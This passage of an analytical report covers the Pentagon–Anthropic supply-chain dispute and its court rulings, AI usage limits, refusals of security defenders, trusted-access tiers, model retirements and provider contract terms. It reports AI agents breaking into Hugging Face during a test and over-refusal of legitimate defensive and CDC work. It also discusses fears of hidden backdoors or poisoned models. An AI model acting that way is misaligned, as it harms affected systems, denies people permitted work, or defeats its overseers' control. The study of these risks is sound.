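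Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to obtain Claude without the restrictions. That law lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

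The department had a serious argument. Thayer (2026), who filed a brief on its side, grants in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. But he argues that a supplier of critical AI creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses. Anthropic did not dispute that the military makes military decisions, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if the department and Anthropic could not agree.

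### How the government dropped Claude

President Trump ordered federal agencies to drop Anthropic at 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline passed. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was having the company designated a supply-chain risk. He also said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic, even if it was unrelated to defence. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute gave him the power to impose this ban.

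The formal paperwork came afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page memo dated March 2, the next working day, and on March 3 Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws. This designation bars a supplier from certain government systems. The department's chief information officer then sent a memo ordering staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Judge Lin dates that memo March 5, while Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a news report on the second court's opinion, gives March 6.

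Civilian agencies moved much faster. Trump had allowed a six-month phase-out for "Agencies like the Department of War". Other agencies could have read this as covering them, but few waited. The General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, suspended all Anthropic models on its shared AI platform that Friday. State Department staff were told "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". On Saturday the Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected a request to authorise a Claude model. On Tuesday the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended its access. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, told its teams to pause any work it funded that used Anthropic's AI.

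Civilian agencies cut off Claude within days, and Judge Lin mentions no public service that failed as a result. This is weak evidence that the agencies lost little, because the record before her covered who had obeyed the order, and agencies had no reason to report in it any problems from losing Claude. The military department that had accused Anthropic of endangering its operations was still using Claude almost six months later. Hegseth had called for up to six more months of service "to allow for a seamless transition", and in late August Judge Lin still referred to the version of Anthropic's tools "currently in use" at the department. This was partly because she had meanwhile suspended some of the orders, and perhaps also because Claude was harder to remove from military systems.

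Her ruling gives no figure for what it cost the government to replace Claude. The $200 million agreement only capped what the department would pay Anthropic. The other figures concern Anthropic's losses. The company expected to lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients if the measures took full effect, and "multiple billions of dollars" of its 2026 revenue. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration.

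Trade associations told the court that their members were having to re-engineer products they sold to the government, and did not know what to do about work that Claude had already helped to produce. The associations, like Anthropic, wanted the court to see the harm as large, so they may have exaggerated it somewhat. But they raised a problem that a customer could easily miss. A supplier's model may have written part of a product that doesn't otherwise use it, and removing the model from a network leaves open whether that product is still acceptable.

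### Could Anthropic stop a running copy?

Michael's memo relied heavily on the possibility that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation if it felt that someone had crossed its "redlines". He also wrote that the model might contain hidden backdoors. He warned of "drift", meaning that Claude could get worse as Anthropic introduced new data.

Anthropic's chief science officer and its head of public sector work replied in statements that the company could not access a model after delivery and that a delivered model did not drift. The government version includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the monitor cannot block anything or affect the model's answers. Commercial customers get a different product, with safeguards that can intervene during use.

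The government then changed its argument. On March 17 Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off the military's Claude before or during an operation. His second declaration, a week later, omitted this claim and discussed only the risk from updates. Government lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access to a deployed model was "not DoW's true concern". The department had also begun auditing its existing Anthropic technology for malicious intrusions, but did not claim to have found any.

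There is good reason to believe Anthropic's claim that it has no kill switch, even though its evidence came from its own employees, who had an interest in saying so. The department runs the networks, had started looking for a way in, and needed only one example to prove its point, but it offered none. This finding applies only to this arrangement and this supplier. A contractor or cloud company that operates the machines can presumably still turn them off.

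Anthropic also could not enforce its two limits, which bound the military only by contract. If an officer had used Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, the company might never have found out. The limits depended on the department following the contract and on someone telling Anthropic if it did not.

An Anthropic executive made the dispute worse by asking a military software contractor about the use of Claude in an operation. According to press reports in the court record, described in Bot Mutiny, the contractor was Palantir, a data-analysis company, and the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Michael wrote that the episode had raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Anthropic suggested that it was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department before the February orders that the company did not object to that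 use. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to interfere.

He also accused Anthropic of demanding "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later said he was referring to a December meeting at which Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits. A commander would understandably dislike having to call a software company during a crisis, but this was a term in a negotiation, and it would have given Anthropic no technical means of stopping anyone who did not call.

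### Could it shape the next version?

Anthropic has this power and says so openly. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the second court, the federal appeals court in Washington known as the D.C. Circuit, described how the company trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, such as making biological or nuclear weapons, and to follow a written "constitution" of values. The court noted that such restrictions had stopped Claude more than once from doing what government users asked. The example that the government kept citing in California was Claude's refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version.

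By the summer, the government mainly feared that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future model by training it to follow the company's moral views during an operation. Judge Lin rejected this argument for lack of evidence. The department decides whether and when to install a new Claude model, and it did not show that its own tests would miss a problem. It also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, meaning one whose inner workings nobody fully understands.

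The D.C. Circuit's majority put much less value on the power to refuse new versions. Anthropic had told the court that it had no back door or remote kill switch. The judges answered that the company still shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". A military can avoid its supplier's latest decisions by keeping its old model, but that model becomes more outdated with every release.

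Even a customer that holds a working copy of a model depends on someone to make the next one, and can be under pressure to accept whatever comes with it. The department's tests would probably reveal a new model that openly refused military tasks, but they might miss a flaw that a supplier had deliberately hidden and that appeared only in conditions nobody had thought to test. There was no sign that Anthropic had hidden anything, and it had been arguing about its restrictions in the newspapers, which would be unlikely if it were planning sabotage.

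The same reasoning applies to any company that trains closed models for the military. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Judge Gregory Katsas said at the hearing in May that "the model is still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". They could have said the same of models from OpenAI, which announced its own deal with the Pentagon at about the time of the break. Accepting "all lawful uses" removes the contractual dispute, but the supplier still decides how its next model behaves. After replacing Anthropic, the department therefore had to trust a different company just as much.

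### Could it refuse to supply more?

Anthropic could decline to renew a contract or to sell the next model, like any other supplier, and in February it refused to sell on the terms the department wanted. But it never withdrew Claude. The department ended the relationship, and Anthropic offered to help with the move.

A domestic supplier's freedom to refuse its own government may also be limited. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to keep supplying Claude. Trump warned in his order of "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during the phase-out. Neither man carried out his threat, so no court decided whether the government could make an AI company provide a model without its usual restrictions. Compelling a company to train a good new model would be even harder.

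Hegseth threatened to treat Anthropic both as essential to national security and as a danger to it, which Judge Lin saw as a contradiction. A company can be both, since a customer has most to fear from a supplier it cannot do without. But using the Defense Production Act would have left Anthropic training the military's models against its will, which would have been a strange remedy if Hegseth had really feared sabotage.

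The government's later conduct also suggests that it still wanted Anthropic's products. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote "I think we are very close here". In April, according to news reports that Judge Lin cites, NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, began using Mythos.

### Why two courts reached opposite results

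Hegseth had made the two designations under different laws, so Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. It filed both cases on March 9. On March 26, Judge Lin suspended the February orders and one designation while she considered the case. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation, which remained in force. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case entry, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, quotes the judges as weighing "financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military's AI supply during a war.

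| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A defence law that followed concerns raised in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Systems covered | The military's national security systems | Federal agencies' information technology |
| Who may pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Broadest form of interference | "otherwise subvert" | "otherwise manipulate" |
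| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit, which alone may review it |
| Result | Set aside on August 27 | Upheld 2–1 on September 25 |

Both laws define a supply-chain risk with a list that begins with sabotage and the malicious introduction of an unwanted function. Judge Lin held that the older law concerns covert acts and hacking by adversaries, and that an American company does not become an adversary by arguing openly about a contract. The department's 2012 instructions attributed the danger to "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". She also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps. He gave Congress no discussion of milder measures, and the risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, although the regulations required it to come from the under secretary for intelligence.

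Katsas, writing for himself and Rao, held that the 2018 law covers anyone, not just an adversary, who may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function, whatever the motive. His definitions are quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis from a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court. To manipulate is "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and to deny is "to decline to grant or allow". Under these definitions, a company that trains its model to refuse some tasks does both. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

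Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing she had already called the department's actions a "spectacular overreach", according to Whitford (2026), in *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*. In her opinion she argued that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and therefore covers only subversive acts that someone carries out by deception. It does not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She also pointed out what the majority's reading would mean for whoever replaced Anthropic. That company would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk becoming a national security threat itself. (The Clearinghouse summary has her arguing that Anthropic did fit the definition, which is the reverse of her position.)

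The wording partly supports each side. Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list, which suggests that the others do not all require malice. But if "manipulate" covers any deliberate control over how a product works, it is hard to see why Congress mentioned sabotage, and almost every software company that builds limits into its products would qualify. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words about the law point to a different kind of threat. Henderson's reading is more convincing, mainly because the majority's has so few limits.

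The two rulings can both stand because they interpret different laws. The D.C. Circuit wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. The surviving designation is enough to keep Claude out of the Defense Department's systems and its contractors' work on them. Judge Lin's ruling protects Anthropic from the government-wide ban and from Hegseth's boycott. It does not require any agency to use Claude, and she stressed that the department could choose any supplier it liked.

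The courts' views on the Constitution are much harder to reconcile. Judge Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, in breach of the First Amendment. She relied on the insults in Trump's and Hegseth's posts and on Michael's memo, which listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among his reasons. The D.C. Circuit found that the department had excluded Anthropic because it refused a contract term. Amodei's refusal and his public statement came on the same day, so the timing fits both explanations. The breadth of the February orders favours Judge Lin's explanation, since a dispute over military contract terms does not explain why the housing finance regulator had to give up Claude. The contract dispute more easily explains the exclusion from defence systems, taken alone, although Judge Lin considered that designation retaliatory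 too.

They also disagreed about whether the government should have heard Anthropic before acting. Judge Lin saw no emergency that justified acting without notice. She cited a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier, which had faulted the government for not giving the Chinese company Hesai a chance to respond before labelling it a military company. In Anthropic's case, the D.C. Circuit accepted a hearing held afterward. The judges thought an earlier hearing would have changed nothing, because the department had sent its supporting material on March 19, Anthropic had replied, and Hegseth had turned the company down on June 3.

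The majority and Judge Lin also disagreed about whether the department needed a designation at all. The department could have ended its own contracts with Anthropic at any time, but Claude also reached the military inside other companies' products. The majority accepted that Hegseth could prefer "a clean break" to an inquiry into every contractor's use of it. Judge Lin replied that ordinary procurement rules already seem to deal with unwanted subcontractors, and that Michael had not mentioned the problem in his memo. Removing a model that is built into suppliers' products is a real difficulty, and a hospital or bank would face it too.

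### The state of the appeals

On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). It also argues that the ruling conflicts with Judge Lin's decision and with earlier rulings of the Supreme Court and the D.C. Circuit.

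The court had apparently not answered by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases is a small sample, but the split vote and the conflict with another court also make a rehearing more likely than usual. In California, the government had appealed against Judge Lin's temporary March order, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

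Defence contractors have to decide what to do before the court cases end. Lawyers at Blank Rome advised them to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. The surviving designation does not require this, but a contractor may find it cheaper to drop Claude everywhere than to prove that none of its military work depends on it.

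## How do limits, refusals and model retirements affect critical users?

A hospital or power company can keep its account and still find that the model is slow, fails for an hour, refuses a particular task or is close to retirement. Few such customers will ever have a dispute like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon, but these smaller losses are routine, and customers often learn of them only when something stops working.

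### Limits and outages

Large models need scarce and expensive hardware, so providers cap how much each customer can use them. An API limit typically counts requests and tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, over a period such as a minute. A hospital that sends a few very long patient records can reach its token limit while still far below its request limit. The provider then rejects further requests until the period ends, and well-built software waits and tries again.

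OpenAI sets a customer's limits by its "usage tier", which goes up automatically as the customer uses the service more. This suits a company with steady traffic, but a utility that keeps an AI tool for emergencies could still be in a low tier when one happens.

Subscriptions can have weekly limits too. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page for security customers, Max and Ultra subscribers can use up to half of their weekly allowance on the Mythos and Fable models. After that, they have to pay extra or switch to another model. A small team investigating a break-in might use up a week's allowance in a day or two.

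When there isn't enough capacity for everyone, the provider decides which customers to serve. Anthropic cited a shortage as one reason for cutting off Windsurf. Larger customers can often protect themselves by paying for reserved capacity.

Outages are harder to avoid by paying more. Providers usually express availability as a percentage, which can make a service sound more reliable than it is. A service that works 99.9% of the time can be down for 43 minutes in a 30-day month, and one that works 99% of the time can be down for more than seven hours. The percentage also doesn't show whether the failures came in one block or in many short bursts. A contract may compensate the customer for downtime, but only afterwards.

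It can be hard to tell an overloaded service from a refusal. An early draft of *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), which tested whether models would carry out simulated break-ins, reported a 42% refusal rate for Claude. The failures turned out to be capacity errors on Anthropic's API, and the researchers withdrew the figure. These errors are little evidence of Claude's normal reliability, but an operator that mistook them for refusals would waste time rewording its prompts when it needed to wait or try another provider.

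### Why models refuse defenders

A security analyst who finds strange code on a server needs to know what it does, how it got in and whether it would work on other machines. An attacker may ask the same questions in the same words. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 requests that students had made while defending live systems in an American competition. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests, with vague answers counted as refusals. They refused 43.8% of requests for help with system hardening, which means closing off weaknesses before an attacker can use them. They also refused more of the requests in which students said they had permission (21.8%, against 11.6% of other requests), perhaps because attackers often claim permission too.

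Those models are long out of date, but newer ones have the same problem. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents that were taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that its security team had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions. The team first sent them to commercial models, which a news report, *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, identifies as Claude Opus and Fable. The provider's filters blocked the requests because they were full of real attack commands. The team then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own hardware and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

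The disclosure does not state how much time was lost to the refusals. A company with fewer AI engineers, or without suitable hardware, would probably have lost more. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, quotes the chief executive, Clem Delangue, as saying that in the middle of an attack "you can't have your tools refusing to examine malicious payloads". Delangue has an interest in making this argument because his business depends on open models. The company's disclosure is more moderate and states that the episode is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

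David Sacks went further, complaining that guardrails had "impaired defensive security". He had earlier defended the June order against Anthropic by arguing that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards. Platformer reported that the Trump administration had itself forced companies to limit their models' cyber abilities as a condition of release. A filter can miss a determined attacker and still block a legitimate defender, so both of Sacks's complaints may be right.

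*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent measurements. It asked ten models to do three things with each of 430 pieces of vulnerable software: find and explain a flaw, write a small demonstration that a known flaw is real (a proof of concept), and write a working attack. Security experts rated how far each demonstration would take someone towards a working attack. The study counted explanations and low-risk demonstrations as safe, and everything else as risky.

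Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request, but they also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones. None of the five wrote even a low-risk demonstration, so they differed only in how many requests for explanations they refused. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refused five of these 430 requests, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 refused almost half. A team that wants to understand its own code may therefore have little trouble with one provider and a great deal with another. The result for Opus 5.5 probably overstates how much help a user would lose, because the researchers recorded a refusal whenever Anthropic passed a request to an older model, Opus 5, which might still have given a useful answer.

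The three open-weight models hardly refused anything. They completed 62–68% of the safe tasks that the researchers could check and 59–64% of the risky ones, so they help attackers about as much as defenders. It is also hard to decide exactly what a filter should block. Pairs of the experts gave a demonstration the same rating only 52.5% of the time, though they agreed on whether it was safe or risky 82.4% of the time.

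Of the closed models' 5,614 refusals, 99.5% came from the provider's filters, not the model. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back, it said that its filters deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless, as a "safety margin", and that this margin was much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Fable 5.1's filters make fewer mistakes than Fable 5's did at launch, but Anthropic says they are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

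Most customers notice little effect from these filters. At launch, Anthropic said that Fable 5's filters would pass requests to another model in under 5% of sessions, including those where a request was correctly stopped (The Hacker News, 2026). But that figure is an average over all users, most of whom never paste attack code into a prompt, so the rate may be higher for those who do.

### The CDC's blocked prompts

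Public health has a similar problem, since researchers studying a dangerous germ may ask about the same properties as someone who wants to use it as a weapon. In 2025, Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) because the agency was using the commercial version, which had filters and training meant for the general public.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic worked with the government and outside partners so that the CDC could use Claude in a way that suited its "mission and expertise". Anthropic was still describing the problem as "now almost resolved" in emails with the Pentagon that began in December 2025. The court found no sign that the CDC thought the limits were malicious or was unhappy with the outcome.

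A national agency can get a provider's attention, but a regional hospital that buys Claude through an integrator would first have to persuade the integrator to take up its case. The hospital might do better to wait for the provider to make an improvement for all customers, as sometimes happens. For example, after launching Fable 5, Anthropic consulted experts and retrained its biology filter, which it says now blocks many fewer harmless requests.

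### Trusted access for security teams

OpenAI and Anthropic both try to reduce wrongful refusals in security work by checking who the customer is. OpenAI began in February with *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). In May, *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gave examples of the same request at different levels of access. When a user asked for a proof of concept for a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites, ordinary GPT-5.5 declined and the version for approved defenders wrote it. When the user then asked to try the attack on a live website, the defenders' version declined as well. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to be more permissive, complied.

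OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers in August, as it announced in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Anthropic replaced its single level of access with three in October.

| Tier | Intended work | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Code review, malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | Approved defenders |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Advanced vulnerability research, authorised attack tests | Approved defenders, after separate approval |
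| Anthropic: Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals; target for a decision is two days |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack tools | Organisations, up to 75 users; target is two weeks, currently longer |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Authorised attack tests on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations, up to 25 users; reviewed with the US government, no target |

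Anthropic says Defense Access suits most operators of critical infrastructure. Its two-day target is fast for vetting but slow for a company that applies after an attack has begun.

Approval for a lower tier may change less than the customer expects. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports how often different versions responded to requests for advanced security work, such as getting past a login. Ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5% of them. The Daybreak Blue version, which runs without OpenAI's outer filters, responded to 2%. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the Daybreak Red model, responded to 95%. These figures suggest that the model's own training still blocks this kind of work once the filters are gone. They don't measure wrongful refusals, because an attacker could have sent the same requests.

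OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can "also block legitimate defensive work", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*. Anthropic warns approved customers that filters may still block work their tier allows. It is hard to know how often this happens because Saebo and colleagues tested none of the special security models. Anthropic's programme covers only security, so it would not have helped the CDC if the agency's prompts had triggered a biology filter.

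Customers approved for special access face additional ways to lose access. If an organisation using Anthropic's developer console exceeds its seat limit, which counts administrators, all its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within the limit. From December 15, 2026, customers with Defense Access can no longer connect with API keys, so automated jobs that still use one will fail. Anthropic also normally requires customers to let it retain their data, and it can narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

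Many hospitals and utilities buy their security from outside firms, which need separate approval for each service they offer to clients. Anthropic accepts applications from firms whose own staff use Claude. It also accepts applications for some defensive products in which the client cannot direct the model, but not yet for products that let the client write prompts.

An organisation's location and customers also affect its access. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists as factors an organisation's legal environment and the risk that someone could compel it to give up its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. A foreign grid operator that wants the top tier depends on a review involving the US government, much as American operators in June depended on being among its trusted partners.

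### When the model changes

A customer can usually request a model by an alias, such as "latest", or by the name of a fixed version, called a snapshot. The documentation for OpenAI's *Daybreak Red* lists an alias that points to GPT-5.6-Cyber by default. When OpenAI points the alias at a newer model, everyone using the alias switches to that model. A customer who "pins" a snapshot by requesting it by name stays on the same version, so that, according to OpenAI, "performance and behavior remain consistent".

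A provider can change which requests get through without changing a pinned model version, because the filters that cause nearly all refusals sit outside the model. Anthropic did this when it retrained the biology filter on Fable 5, which benefited users. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic changed course in June after a backlash against Fable 5 giving weaker answers to some requests without telling users. A hidden downgrade can do more harm than an open refusal, because the user has no reason to double-check the answer.

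Snapshots also expire. TrustList's software directory listing *GPT-6-Cyber* (2026) gives February 1, 2027 as the retirement date for the preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI released the preview on May 7, 2026, so if the date is right, it will have lasted less than nine months. A hospital that took six months to approve a model with that lifespan could use it for less than three months, though providers may keep ordinary models for longer than previews. Switching to the newer model may also need new permission. According to TrustList, GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released in November, requires approval beyond Daybreak Red.

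A newer model can be more capable and still be worse for a particular job. Saebo and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Terra refused six of 157 low-risk demonstrations, while the later GPT-6.1 Terra refused all of them. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded at 78% of the safe tasks it accepted, compared with 60% for the older Opus 4.8, but it accepted fewer of them. In 2023, researchers at Stanford and Berkeley had already noticed large changes in GPT-4's answers within three months.

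An operator may therefore have to repeat its tests after an upgrade, just as it would after changing supplier. For example, doctors might approve a note-writing tool after comparing several hundred of its notes with recordings and finding that it occasionally left out an allergy. A new model might make fewer mistakes overall but leave out doses instead, and staff who had learned to check the allergies would not notice the missing doses. A factory's tool could fail because the new model wrote dates in a format that the next program could not read. The factory could catch that error by rerunning its old test cases overnight, but the hospital would need doctors to read the new notes.

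### How these losses compare with a cutoff

The evidence allows only a rough comparison of how often each kind of disruption occurs. Usage limits apply to every customer all the time, and providers eventually retire every model version. Refusals affect a few percent of ordinary sessions but a large share of some security work. Only a small number of full cutoffs became public in 2025 and 2026.

A cutoff usually does more damage than refusals do. After the February order, an anonymous Food and Drug Administration employee told NOTUS that there was "no substitute" for Claude for serious scientific work, and that losing it would wipe out 18 months of effort. The same staff still had access to ChatGPT and Gemini. This is only one person's view. The CDC, by contrast, lost Claude's help only with the prompts it refused, and had a supplier willing to fix the problem.

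Refusals and usage limits matter most in emergencies. Refusals are more likely during a cyberattack because defenders need to show the model attack code, while there is no particular reason for a commercial dispute or government order to coincide with one. Users are also more likely to reach usage limits when a crisis multiplies the number of requests. Hugging Face still had access to the commercial models in July, but for its most urgent work they were as little use as if the providers had closed its account.

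## What do contracts and laws guarantee?

Most contracts don't oblige the provider to restore a hospital's access to an AI model. They offer a month's notice at best and a discount on a future bill, and they cap damages at what the hospital paid in the past year. The hospital will usually get even less if a government ordered the cutoff. Banks and government agencies have some stronger rights, but most of the relevant law requires operators to prepare for losing access and doesn't guarantee them a service.

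### The standard terms

Most small customers accept a provider's published terms unchanged. The table compares four sets: Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* as of November 2026, OpenAI's services agreement from May 2025, Google Cloud's terms from October 2025, and the AWS customer agreement from June 2026. AWS, Amazon's cloud company, sells access to other developers' models through a service called Bedrock. OpenAI issued a newer version of its agreement in January 2026. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, quotes clauses from that version, and they match the older text.

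| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | AWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ending the contract without a reason | 30 days' notice | No general right during an agreed term | 30 days' notice | 30 days' notice |
| Changing the terms | 30 days after posting | 30 days' notice if the change is material; signed orders mostly exempt | 30 days after posting if the change is material | On posting |
| Discontinuing a service | No notice period in the main terms | Email if an update materially reduces the service | 12 months' notice, with exceptions | 12 months' notice, with exceptions |
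| Sale of the provider's business | Contract can pass to the buyer | Contract can pass to the buyer with 30 days' notice | Notice within 30 days after a change of control | Contract can pass to the buyer |

OpenAI gives customers the best protection against a provider suddenly deciding to end the contract. During an agreed term, it can end the contract only for particular reasons, such as a breach that the customer has not fixed within thirty days. But it can decline to renew at the end of the term by giving thirty days' notice. A hospital could easily spend that long choosing a replacement, with no time left to test it.

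### Stopping at once

All four companies can also cut a customer off immediately in some circumstances, such as when the law requires it. Anthropic has some of the broadest grounds. It can suspend a customer if serving that customer would become materially more expensive, or if one of Anthropic's suppliers cuts Anthropic off. It promises to make reasonable efforts to give written notice, but accepts no liability for the customer's losses. The clause about costs might cover a shortage of computing capacity like the one Anthropic mentioned when it cut off Windsurf, though Windsurf's contract is not public.

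OpenAI promises a little more. If it suspends access in a security emergency, it will try to keep the suspension narrow and will cooperate to restore access once the customer has fixed the problem. But it defines a security emergency to include any use that could reasonably expose OpenAI to liability.

AWS can end a contract immediately to comply with "the law or requests of governmental entities". In June, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 because officials asked it to, although it had no legal duty to do so. A similar request would allow AWS to end a customer's contract. AWS can also end a contract immediately if a partner whose technology it uses stops working with it. In either case, the customer loses the usual thirty days to retrieve its data.

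Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all require customers to obey US export controls. If Anthropic had kept Fable 5 running for Americans in June, an American hospital would probably have been responsible for keeping its foreign doctors off the model. Google can terminate immediately if it reasonably believes a customer has broken export law or caused Google to break it.

### Changes to the rules, the model or the owner

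A provider that tightens its usage policy can put a customer in breach even if the customer changes nothing. OpenAI exempts customers who have signed an order form from most such updates until they renew, but not from updates the law requires. Customers of the other three companies may have thirty days to adapt, or none with AWS. AWS does give 90 days' notice before it weakens its availability promises.

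Google and AWS promise twelve months' notice before discontinuing a service, but this may not protect a customer who depends on one version of a model. Google does not have to give notice if it offers a "materially similar" replacement. It could argue that a newer Gemini model qualifies, though a hospital's own tests might show material differences. Google can also skip the notice to avoid "a substantial economic or material technical burden". If OpenAI makes its service materially worse, the customer has five business days after the email to decide whether to leave, but a hospital might need longer to notice any difference in its notes.

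Customers have almost no say in who owns their provider. A European utility that chose a supplier partly because of its owners could learn that the supplier had been sold after the sale was complete, and none of the four contracts gives the utility a specific right to terminate because of a sale. It could usually still terminate under the contract's ordinary rules, after paying whatever it had already committed to spend.

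### Uses the provider does not support

Some critical uses violate the provider's contract from the start. Google bans "High-Risk Activities", which it defines as those where a failure of the service could reasonably be expected to lead to death, injury, or damage to property or the environment. Its examples include life support, air traffic control and nuclear facilities. A customer that violates Google's ordinary usage policy gets 24 hours to correct the problem, but Google can immediately suspend one that violates this ban. A grid operator that used Gemini to make switching decisions would therefore have a weak claim to continued service.

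OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, state that its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. Doctors who use its healthcare product must not rely primarily on its answers when making decisions about a patient, and must not use it to analyse medical images or heart traces. Anthropic leaves customers to judge whether an answer suits their purpose and whether a person should review it.

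These clauses protect the provider from lawsuits, but following them is also sensible. A hospital that follows OpenAI's rule will depend less on the model, because its doctors must be able to reach each decision without it.

### What larger customers can negotiate

The published terms allow private deals. Google's published terms do not apply to a customer that has signed a separate offline agreement. OpenAI's order form overrides the rest of its contract where the two conflict, and Anthropic accepts amendments that both sides sign. These deals are confidential, so it is hard to know what large customers obtain. A bank would have most reason to ask for longer notice, a higher cap on damages and a usage policy that stays fixed for the whole term. No provider can promise any customer that it will disobey a lawful government order.

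Customers can buy some protection. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock introduces Reserved Service tier* (2025), they can reserve a guaranteed number of tokens per minute for important applications. This helps when the service is busy, but not if the model is withdrawn.

Custom contracts can also favour the provider. OpenAI typically uses them to make sure that large partners follow its terms. Its contract with Cursor let OpenAI cancel within a limited time after a change of ownership, a right that its standard agreement does not include.

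A hospital that buys from an integrator may have no claim against the model's provider. OpenAI's and Google's contracts exclude third-party rights, so the hospital can only pursue the integrator, which may have promised the hospital more than its own supplier guaranteed. Several sets of terms may also apply. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* states that models on the platform may carry the seller's own licence, and Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* include provisions for Claude on Bedrock.

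### What nineteen days would pay

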